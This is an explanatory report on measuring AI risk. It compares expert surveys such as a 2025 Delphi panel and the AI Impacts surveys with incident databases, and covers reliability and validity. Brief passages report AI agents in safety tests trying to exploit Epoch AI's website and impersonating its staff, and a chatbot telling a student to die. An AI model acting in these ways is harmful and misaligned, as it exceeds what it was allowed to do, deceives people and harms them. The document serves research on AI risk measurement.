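# Expert Perception Surveys and Incident Data as Measures of AI Risk

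## What do expert surveys and incident records each try to measure?

Expert surveys and incident records are the two main sources of figures on the risk from artificial intelligence (AI). In an expert survey, researchers ask specialists how likely or severe they think various harms are. An incident record is a database of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm.

Expert surveys and incident records produce results that look very different. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Delphi study of 272 AI experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if governments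 and companies carry on as they are. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, drawn from three public databases. In one incident, from November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles, all from the crowdsourced AI Incident Database.

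The experts estimated the odds of an event that has never happened, while the databases record past incidents. Nine thousand incidents in under eleven years are compatible with a 20% chance of catastrophe and also with a 0.2% chance, because a list of chatbot failures and car crashes does not establish the odds of an event that kills a million people. A panel could also get those odds exactly right without knowing how many people chatbots harmed last year. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, not as "calibrated real-world frequencies".

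### Risk joins probability to severity

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US standards agency NIST, defines it in nearly the same way.

Two harms can carry equal risk but produce very different incident records. Suppose a chatbot error costs someone $1,000 and happens a thousand times a year, while a failure in a financial system would cost $1 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any year. Multiplying probability by severity gives each an expected loss of $1 million a year. After five years, a perfect incident record would hold about 5,000 entries for the chatbot error and, with a probability of 99.5%, none for the financial failure.

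Even for common harms, a count of incidents is not a probability. Abraham and colleagues argue that the databases cannot measure risk unless someone adds data on how widely people use the systems and how often incidents reach the record. The reasoning fits in one line:

recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × reporting probability

Exposure is the amount of use during which an incident could occur, such as miles driven or queries answered. Reporting probability is the chance that an incident is recorded. If self-driving cars cover 10 million miles, cause two harmful events per million miles, and half of those events get reported, the database gains 10 entries. If it gains 20 the next year, the cars may have become twice as dangerous, they may have driven twice as far, or reporters may have caught every event instead of half. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI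 Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) criticises raw counts from any source for the same ambiguity. California's self-driving programme is a rare case where analysts can separate the factors, because state law requires companies testing these cars on public roads to report collisions, and the state also has figures for the miles driven.

### Four meanings of "unsafe"

Calling an AI company "unsafe" can mean at least four things: that its future systems might do enormous damage, which is the kind of risk the 272 experts were judging; that its products are hurting people now; that it has poor safety practices, such as weak testing before release; or that it discloses too little about what it does for outsiders to judge how safe it is.

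Separate indexes measure companies' safety practices and their openness. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on their safety practices, and the best overall grade, Anthropic's, was a C+. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main AI models. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the 13 companies in the 2025 edition averaged 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM's score means that outsiders can learn a great deal about how it builds its models, but those models could still be dangerous. A company that scored 14 could in principle be running excellent tests in private.

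In practice, the four meanings get mixed. The overall grade in the AI Safety Index is an average of six domain grades. One domain, Information Sharing, is largely about openness, and another, Current Harms, includes benchmark results and publicly reported incidents, so the overall grade combines practices, disclosure and present harm. Information Sharing is the highest-graded domain for each of the three top-ranked companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), so their openness raises a grade that readers will take as a measure of safety. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its reviewers struggle to tell poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose.

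Disclosure is also a poor guide to harm, at least in the one setting where researchers have matched the two on a large scale. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents for which the company involved had filed reports with the US securities regulator both before and after the event. In half of the cases, the company had disclosed that type of risk neither before the event nor in its next filing. Securities law limits what this shows, since companies must report only what a reasonable investor would care about, and much harm to the public never threatens the share price.

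Present harm and future risk can differ widely. A laboratory's internal model will generate few public incidents even if it is very dangerous, while a popular and fairly harmless chatbot may generate hundreds.

### Perception, experience and incidents

A perception measure is a figure based on what people judge or believe. The Delphi percentages and the company grades are both perception measures. The best-known example for corruption is the Corruption Perceptions Index, in which the campaign group Transparency International combines surveys and expert assessments of how corrupt countries seem.

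An experience measure is based on what people report has happened to them. The International Crime Victims Survey, a United Nations project, asked people whether any government official had asked or expected them to pay a bribe for their services in the past year. Donchev and Ujhelyi (2013), in *What Do Corruption Indices Measure?*, calculate that in the 2000 round an average of 10.4% of respondents across countries reported this, ranging from 0.1% in the United Kingdom to 36% in Uganda. AI research has few such measures. The closest may be surveys of exposure to scams, which Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining with census data to estimate how many people face voice-cloning fraud.

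The AI Incident Database is an incident measure, comparable to a register of officials convicted of corruption. Both can grow even when the underlying problem does not. The register, for example, would grow if prosecutors worked harder, whether or not officials took more bribes. Researchers can sometimes do better by measuring the problem directly. Donchev and Ujhelyi describe an objective measure of corruption that the economist Benjamin Olken built for road construction projects in Indonesian villages, which did not depend on complaints or prosecutions.

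| Measure | Who supplies it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert forecast | A panel of specialists | What informed people expect, even for events with no precedent | Little to check it against |
| Expert grade of a company | Reviewers who read its documents | A comparison of safety practices | Silence and bad practice look alike |
| Transparency score | Researchers with a checklist | How much a company discloses | No evidence that the practices work |
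| Experience survey | Members of the public, or firms | How common a frequent harm is | Misses rare harms and unnoticed ones |
| Incident record | Journalists, curators, sometimes companies under a legal duty | That a kind of harm occurs, and how | Counts mix danger, use and reporting |

The rows in the table are less independent than they look. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats incident data and expert judgement as separate inputs to a risk model, but notes that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on. If an expert spends a week reading about chatbot incidents before filling in a survey, their answers partly reflect the incident record.

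### How to tell a good measure from a bad one

All of these measures are estimates of a latent quantity, which researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from imperfect signals. In *Governance Indicators*, Kaufmann and Kraay (2008) treat the quality of government this way, with every indicator a proxy that contains error. For corruption, Donchev and Ujhelyi make the latent quantity concrete as the number of bribe demands an average person will face in a year.

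Incident data need the same treatment, because a count can include misclassified incidents. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used language models to sort several thousand security incidents into categories, then checked samples by hand. In the worst category, only 13% of the incidents the models had put there belonged. A count of 100 in that category would include about 13 real cases, and the models would have filed other real cases elsewhere. The true rate can't be observed directly, so the two researchers had to estimate it. They compare the correction to subtracting two pounds each time from the weight shown on a bathroom scale that reads two pounds heavy.

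That scale also shows the difference between reliability and validity, which people often use interchangeably. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or parallel measurements give the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. Validity is the degree to which a measure tracks what it is meant to measure. A scale that reads exactly two pounds heavy every morning is perfectly reliable but wrong. Or suppose that every year 10% of a country's residents face a demand for a bribe. If a panel estimates the share at 30%, 30% and 31% in three successive years, its estimates are reliable but far too high. Estimates of 6%, 14% and 10% would be right on average, but nobody should trust the estimate for any single year.

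A measure can lack validity because of what it combines, even when every entry is recorded correctly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for AI insurance, contains an incident index that adds together harms from the AI Incident Database, misuse that companies blocked, and lawsuits that allege harm. A blocked scam and a death both raise the index, so it is hard to say what a given level of it measures. The index may still be useful for showing a rough trend, and the finding that AI use is rising much faster than incidents held up under extensive sensitivity tests.

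Correlation is the usual way to compare two sets of scores. It runs from −1, where one score falls in perfect step as the other rises, through 0, where the scores have no straight-line relationship, to 1, where they rise in perfect step. Kaufmann and Kraay report that economists at the World Bank and the African Development Bank filled in an identical questionnaire about the same countries, and that their ratings for transparency, accountability and corruption in the public sector correlated at 0.67. Squaring that figure shows that one bank's ratings account for about 45% of the variation in the other's. AI forecasts can correlate perfectly even when experts disagree widely about how likely the risks are. If one expert gives three risks chances of 1%, 2% and 3%, and another gives them 10%, 20% and 30%, the experts rank the risks in the same order and the correlation is 1, but the second expert's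 estimates are ten times as high.

Cohen's kappa is a similar measure for labels, such as "harmful" and "not harmful". It measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Suppose two people each sort 100 events and each label 80 of them "not harmful". If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 84 events, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, which means they achieved half of the possible improvement over chance. Allmendinger and colleagues had a language model code their incidents, and its labels on a sample of 100 reached a kappa of 0.92 against those of a human coder, which is very high. This is evidence that the coding is repeatable, but not that the databases had captured the right incidents.

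### Why compare AI risk with corruption?

Researchers have argued for decades about using perceptions to measure corruption, and measuring AI risk raises a similar problem. Bribery is hidden because both parties have reasons to keep quiet, and AI companies decide how much outsiders learn about their safety work. In both fields, expert ratings stood in for the missing information because they were cheap and available, and people then began to act on them.

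Kaufmann and Kraay describe how aid donors' targets for governance reform tempt governments to change rules only to improve their scores. They also show that countries with similar anti-corruption rules can have very different ratings for control of corruption. In 2006, all 41 countries in one set of governance indicators had outlawed the taking of bribes, and all but three had an anti-corruption commission or something similar. The group included the United States, which ranked 23rd of 207 on control of corruption, and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which ranked 200th. Grading AI companies on their published safety frameworks could create the same temptation and miss similar differences in practice.

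The comparison with corruption research is useful mainly because corruption researchers eventually got data to check the ratings against. After surveys had asked people about actual bribes, Donchev and Ujhelyi tested whether countries with more bribery also had worse ratings, and found that experience of bribery predicted perceptions of corruption only weakly. Nobody has run a test that broad on expert ratings of AI.

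The comparison with bribery is weakest for the most severe AI risks. At the average rate in the 2000 survey, 1,000 interviews would find about 104 people who had been asked for a bribe. At the British rate they would find one, so even a survey about bribery can have too little data. No AI catastrophe has killed a million people, so there could be no survey of victims.

AI risk also differs from corruption in ways that matter even for everyday harms. People generally know when an official has asked them for money, but someone refused a bank loan may not know that an algorithm was involved. The workshop report on risk modelling lists attributing incidents to AI rather than to humans among the hard problems. Donchev and Ujhelyi could also assume, as the makers of corruption indices do, that a single number captures how corrupt a country is. That assumption is debatable for corruption and much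 less plausible for AI, where the Delphi panel considered 24 types of risk, from false information to weapons. Finally, a corruption rating describes a country as it is now, so a survey from the same year can test it. A forecast for 2025–2030 can only be tested later, and if an event given a 10% chance then doesn't occur, the forecast may still have been sound.

The corruption evidence therefore applies most directly to company safety grades and judgements about present harm, where outsiders rate something that exists and that others have experienced. It is less useful for estimates of catastrophe. It can show how experts misjudge what they cannot see, but we can't use it to work out how wrong a particular estimate of 10% is.

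## How do experts arrive at estimates of AI risk?

Experts give estimates of AI risk, such as a 10% chance of catastrophe, in response to online surveys. What an estimate means depends on whom the researchers surveyed, how they worded the questions and how they combined the answers. The Delphi study, by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, drew on specialists in AI risk. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has instead surveyed people who publish machine-learning research, few of whom have a particular interest in risk.

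### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues recruited panellists by emailing people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asking participants to nominate colleagues, posting a public form for self-nominations, and approaching professional networks. Panellists needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. The researchers could track responses only for the direct emails and colleague nominations, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. Most of the panel (79%) came from Europe or North America, and only nine people said they worked at a frontier AI company.

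The panellists first answered in September 2025. In October and November they saw histograms of the group's answers and anonymous comments from other panellists, and could revise their own answers. The form was pre-filled with their earlier answers, which stood unless they changed them. Of the 272 panellists, 214 completed all three rounds.

Each of the study's 272 experts chose the areas they knew about and rated severity only for those. The number of raters per area therefore ranged from 34, for environmental harm, to 163, for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

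For each risk they rated, panellists spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Someone might put 5 points on negligible, 20 on minor, 40 on substantial, 25 on severe and 10 on catastrophic. Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and weighting them by those points gives an expected severity of 3.15. The 10 points on catastrophic mean that this person gives catastrophe a 10% probability. The published percentage is the mean of this probability across everyone who rated the risk.

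### What counts as a catastrophe

The scale defines each level for ten kinds of harm. Besides a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, "catastrophic" can mean a global collapse of democracy, permanent authoritarian rule or a total surveillance state. Two panellists could both answer 20%, one imagining an engineered pandemic and the other a great deal of fraud. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the same level may not be equally severe for every kind of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

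The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion in an early draft to $100 billion because annual damage from some of the risks had already passed $10 billion. They left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss doesn't fit any level.

Some panellists were unsure what they were measuring. One asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. Another wrote that even with sensible precautions, it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years. That would be a catastrophe on this scale if losses are summed across years, but it is unclear from the published scale whether they should be. The estimates still have some value, but a 10% chance of such losses is much less startling than a 10% chance of a million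 deaths.

### What the panel estimated

The panel gave every estimate twice, once for "business as usual" and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risk. These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Raters | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
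| Dangerous capabilities (AI able to deceive, hack or design weapons) | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads to unsafe releases) | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

With mitigations, two further risks stayed above 10%: environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%. No risk fell below 5%.

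The average severities of the five risks in the table range only from 3.44 to 3.49, so their order means little. The count of 18 risks above 10% is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, and Saeri and colleagues note that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across the 10% threshold. They calculated these intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the panel's answers and measuring how much the average varies. The intervals estimate how much the results might differ with another panel of similar people, but they don't measure how accurate the panel's judgments are.

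The estimates don't combine easily into an overall probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining them as if the risks were independent, because the panel never estimated a joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, for example, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But some of the catastrophes are partly the same event. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon fits under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

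The drop between the two scenarios is also hard to interpret. The researchers described mitigations in only one sentence because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor answers. As a result, one panellist may have imagined a licensing regime and another voluntary testing. The highest starting estimates fell furthest, which could mean that those risks are easier to reduce or only that the estimates had more room to fall.

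How experts rank risks depends on how the question is asked. In a separate question, all the panellists, whatever their expertise, chose up to three risks that most concerned them. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that list but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may be drawn to vivid risks outside their own field, or may care about things that the severity scale leaves out.

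The study acknowledges likely biases in its panel. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and because participants rated only risks in their own specialities, the ratings for each risk may have come from people especially worried about it. Few of these specialists have a record as forecasters, and forecasters tend to give lower probabilities to extreme outcomes. These factors suggest that the figures are more likely to be too high than too low, though the study provides no way to tell by how much. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's web summary for a general audience, is less cautious. A headline there states that 18 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes, which presents the experts' opinions as a property of the risks.

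### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed a much broader group, machine-learning researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey is the latest with published results, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Respondents to the 2023 survey answered within a year of ChatGPT's launch, and their answers are now best treated as a historical record.

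For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. Of the 18,459 people whose invitations did not bounce, 2,778 (15%) responded. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". A pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate, so they offered everyone $50 to complete the survey, which took a typical respondent about 16 minutes.

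Nearly everyone answered a question about high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist one day, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

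| Question | Respondents | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, can be very different from the mean. For the plain question about AI advances, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of a Harvard audience that reused the question. Ten people answering 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 78% would produce both figures. The three highest answers make up 138 of the 162 points in the total, but lowering all three to 10% would leave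 the median at 5%.

Both figures are valid, but the median better represents a typical researcher, while the mean is more sensitive to the estimates of the most worried. The choice matters when comparing surveys. The Delphi panel's 21.5% is a mean and the machine-learning researchers' 5% is a median, so the two aren't directly comparable. The surveys also covered different groups of people and used different definitions of disaster.

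### The same question in different words

The median estimate in the table for extinction from losing control of AI was 10%, twice the median for extinction from AI in general. This is inconsistent, because the first is one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the questions were assigned at random, so differences between the groups probably don't explain the gap. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

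The forecasts of AI progress changed far more with the wording. Respondents asked about all tasks collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans by 2047, while those asked about all occupations gave the same chance by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, uses this 69-year gap as its main example of framing effects. Since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap, and point out that the questions differed in other ways. People asked about occupations first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and only those asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

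Even the format of the answer affects the estimates. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached, while others gave the probability that it would be reached by certain years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

The most extreme case of answers changing with how a question is asked comes from a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, cited by Grace and colleagues. College graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and were asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates differed from the other graduates' by a factor of nearly a million. If AI researchers were as sensitive to how the question is asked, an answer of 5% might mean very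 little.

AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. It also says that researchers who have thought more about the subject, and so have presumably encountered other small probabilities, give slightly higher answers than others. The first argument is fairly convincing for a median of 5%. But neither argument shows how the same researchers would have answered in the other format, and nobody appears to have tested this. Saeri and colleagues used only one wording for each severity question, so the size of any framing effect in the Delphi results is unknown.

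### Who answers, and who doesn't

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of the 2023 survey complained mainly that the questions were slanted, that the wrong people answered them, and that the answers were guesses.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and objected to assuming that high-level machine intelligence will be built. The objection to that assumption is fair for the question on long-run outcomes. Someone who sees a 5% chance of disaster if such machines exist, and a 60% chance that they ever will, sees a 3% chance of disaster by that route. But the three extinction questions didn't make that assumption, and their medians were at least as high.

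Others objected to the organisation's funders, some of which support effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human survival. AI Impacts answers that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please its funders, and that it spent much of the money on paying respondents to reduce bias. It also notes that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any about extinction. The funding is a reason to check the survey's wording closely, which anyone can do because the wording is public.

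Non-response is a more serious problem, because 85% of those contacted did not answer. About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That is roughly 1,570 people, or 8.5% of the working addresses. Any conclusion about the people who did not reply depends on how similar they are to those who did.

Grace and colleagues tested this by looking up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women and people working in industry were less likely to respond. So were researchers with at least 1,000 citations, who responded at 69% of the base rate. This supports a guess by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored the invitation and told Scientific American that other busy senior people would too. But 59% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more,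 almost the same share as in the whole sample. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among researchers who had been in their field for 20 years or more.

Demographic checks can't show whether people skipped the survey because of their opinions. AI Impacts' best evidence on this comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They were unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. So a large turnout of the most worried researchers does not explain the 5% figure.

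People who disliked the questions could still have biased the result by leaving, as Dietterich did. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. Even if all 492 would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, which is an extreme assumption, including them would only lower the share giving 5% or more from 58% to about 49%, and the median to just below 5%. Bias is harder to rule out among the far larger number who never opened the survey, although the vague invitation gave them little reason to decide based on their views about risk. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents to the 2024 wave for their reasons, only 12 replied. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent what they thought such research would lead to.

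The bias might also be in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Scientific American quotes Mitchell's objection that the six venues left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might well have put less weight on extinction and more on present harms.

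### How much thinking is behind the numbers?

Dietterich's other complaint is that most respondents are not doing "a careful risk analysis". The evidence supports this. Respondents took about 15 minutes to complete the whole survey, and nobody asked them to justify their probabilities. About 200 of them (roughly 7%) gave logically inconsistent answers, such as a lower chance of reaching a milestone within 20 years than within 10. Grace and colleagues removed those answers. They describe their participants as experts in AI, not in forecasting.

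The Delphi panellists had more opportunity to think, because they could write down their reasons, read other people's and return to the question twice. Their comments show that some built their estimates from particular mechanisms. For instance, one panellist rating discrimination gave a 70% chance of substantial harm and a 30% chance of severe harm, arguing that biased systems were spreading through hiring, credit and healthcare without adequate safeguards. The panellist gave reasons, but nothing close to a model, and did not explain why the split should be 70–30 rather than 85–15.

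AI Impacts largely accepts this. It calls the forecasts rough estimates and recommends further analysis rather than acting on the exact numbers. It defends the survey on the grounds that it disproved a common claim that nobody working in AI worried about extinction. The precise probabilities hardly matter for that purpose, but they matter more when someone uses 5% in a cost-benefit calculation.

### Why experts disagree

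Views vary very widely around the averages, but the researchers do not divide neatly into optimists and pessimists, because many are themselves uncertain. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

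Respondents' backgrounds explain some of the remaining variation in estimates. The median probability given to extinction or disempowerment was 10% among those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates, compared with 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America. It was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. This second gap may exist because more thought improves forecasts or because worried people have more reason to think about the subject, and Grace and colleagues can't separate the two explanations.

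The Delphi comments show more clearly what people disagree about. On the risk that AI will pursue its own goals, one panellist doubted that any publicly available system was advanced enough to form goals, while another expected models to complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own by 2030. This is a factual dispute that time will settle. On discrimination, one panellist wanted to hold users more responsible than developers, arguing that we don't blame a knife's maker for a stabbing. Another blamed infrastructure suppliers, because they control which bias-detection tools are available and at what price. Better data might narrow this second dispute but could not end it, because it is partly about who ought to be responsible.

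Saeri and colleagues found that panellists disagreed most about the extremes of severity. They tended to agree that a typical outcome would be "substantial" harm, but differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, the estimate that attracts the most attention. They also disagreed more about risks with no history, such as misaligned AI, than about those with some record, such as cybercrime.

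Some apparent disagreement comes from confusion about the question. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, but the severity scale covered only harm to people, institutions and the environment, and panellists interpreted the question in different ways. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts and warned against treating the low ratings as a judgement that the issue is unimportant.

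### Researchers and the public

Researchers and the public can appear similarly concerned about everyday harms. In 2023, 86% of surveyed AI researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and Grace and colleagues cite a YouGov poll in which 85% of the public were concerned about misleading video and audio deepfakes. The two groups were asked different questions about jobs. In a Gallup poll, 75% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 47% of the researchers were seriously concerned about automation leaving most people "economically powerless". The second outcome is much worse, so the gap may be weak evidence of how researchers and the public differ.

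A larger gap appeared at Harvard, where organisers of a public event on AI surveyed the audience before and after it. Before the event, the median answer to the question about extinction or disempowerment was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%, against a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* offers several explanations. The audience had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the researchers, following considerable progress in AI. They also picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and their question added the condition that AI development would continue "unimpeded". Given these differences, the comparison can't show that the public is ten times as worried as the experts.

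### What a median describes

Even choosing experts involves judgement. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) mentions that the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament invited Zach Stein-Perlman to take part as an AI expert, although he wasn't one. He later co-wrote the 2023 survey.

Different choices produce different medians. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two of the same conferences, and the median probability they gave for an extremely bad long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence was 2%. AI Impacts got 5% in 2023. The Harvard audience, answering a related question, was at around 50%. All three figures can be accurate, because each is the median answer of one group at one time. A median of 5% means that at least half of the people who answered gave 5% or more, and at least half gave 5% or less. It would stay the same if everyone above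 the median doubled their estimate, but inviting different people could change it even if the danger from AI stayed the same.

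## What do AI incident records count, and what do they miss?

Just as survey results depend on who answers, incident records depend on who notices a harm, who reports it, and whether an editor or software picks up the report. The count can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI systems are. Researchers who compared a news-based record of self-driving incidents with compulsory collision reports found little correlation between the two.

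### How an event becomes an entry

In late October 2026, AI agents that the firm Trajectory Labs was running in safety tests began interacting with the website and employees of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The agents tried to exploit the site and impersonated staff. Epoch had not approved the first of these events or been warned of it. Epoch published an account in mid-November, and the AI Incident Database listed the case as Incident 1828.

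This event was unusually easy to record because the target, Epoch, studies AI, recognised what was happening, and wrote about it in English. But Epoch did not name the models or their developers because it had not verified which were involved. A count of incidents by developer would therefore have to leave this one out.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between most harms and an incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up that report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the events reaching each filter got through, fewer than 2% would enter the database.

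Their example of a harm that would probably never be recorded is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. No single applicant can afford to fight it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem. A chatbot answer shocking enough to go viral, or a fatal crash that a regulator investigates, is far more likely to be recorded.

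Editors also affect the count. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions, mostly of news articles, and by spring 2026 just 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of them. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), one of the database's editors, reports that it gained 148 new entries between May and July. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. After noticing reports of AI-generated videos around an election there, he searched back through the local press for cases that foreign media had missed. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

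The same batch includes an earthquake-warning failure from 2023 and a wrongful arrest from 2021. Atherton reported 108 new entries for November 2025 to January 2026. The rise from 108 to 148 is 37%, but some of the increase reflects how much old material the editors worked through.

Classification, the last step, can introduce errors even when the event is well documented. Abraham and colleagues took severity ratings for 75 self-driving incidents from a field in the AI Incident Database. The field lists 72 as negligible or minor and none as severe, although the set includes two well-known fatal crashes, one involving a Tesla in 2016 and the other an Uber test car in 2018. The researchers suspect the field captures regulatory or social impact instead of physical injury.

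Automated classification has its own problems. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to sort the database's reports, and a pilot study that compared eight models with two expert reviewers to test whether the models were consistent enough for the job. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the answer depends on the label. The model that classified its full dataset agreed with expert labels 94% of the time on whether a risk arose before or after a system's release, but only 54% of the time on how serious the risk was.

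### Four databases

The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which also covers hazards, or events that could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles.

The hazard category is broad. Entries from November 2026 include a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, Norway's restrictions on new data centres, and Microsoft's lobbying against a US ban on Chinese components. The summary of the Microsoft entry ends "No actual harm reported." The site classifies job cuts at Qantas as an incident; the airline is outsourcing 850 roles as it adopts more AI. The OECD accurately describes the site as a monitor of "media discourse".

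AIAAIC is an independent repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. RiskNet, the largest of the four, combines reports from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database with several news archives. It uses a language model to select reports for counting, keeping only those that describe a concrete event with an identifiable actor, an AI system, and a time or place.

| Database | Where entries come from | What it includes | Size |
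|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions that editors check | Alleged harms and near harms | Entry numbers up to 1828 in mid-November 2026 |
| OECD monitor | News articles that language models sort | Harms, and hazards that could lead to harm | About 18,900 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Cases that curators select | Incidents and controversies | More than 4,500 reports |
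| RiskNet | Other databases and news archives, screened by language models | Concrete events only | 54,386 incidents from 264,776 reports |

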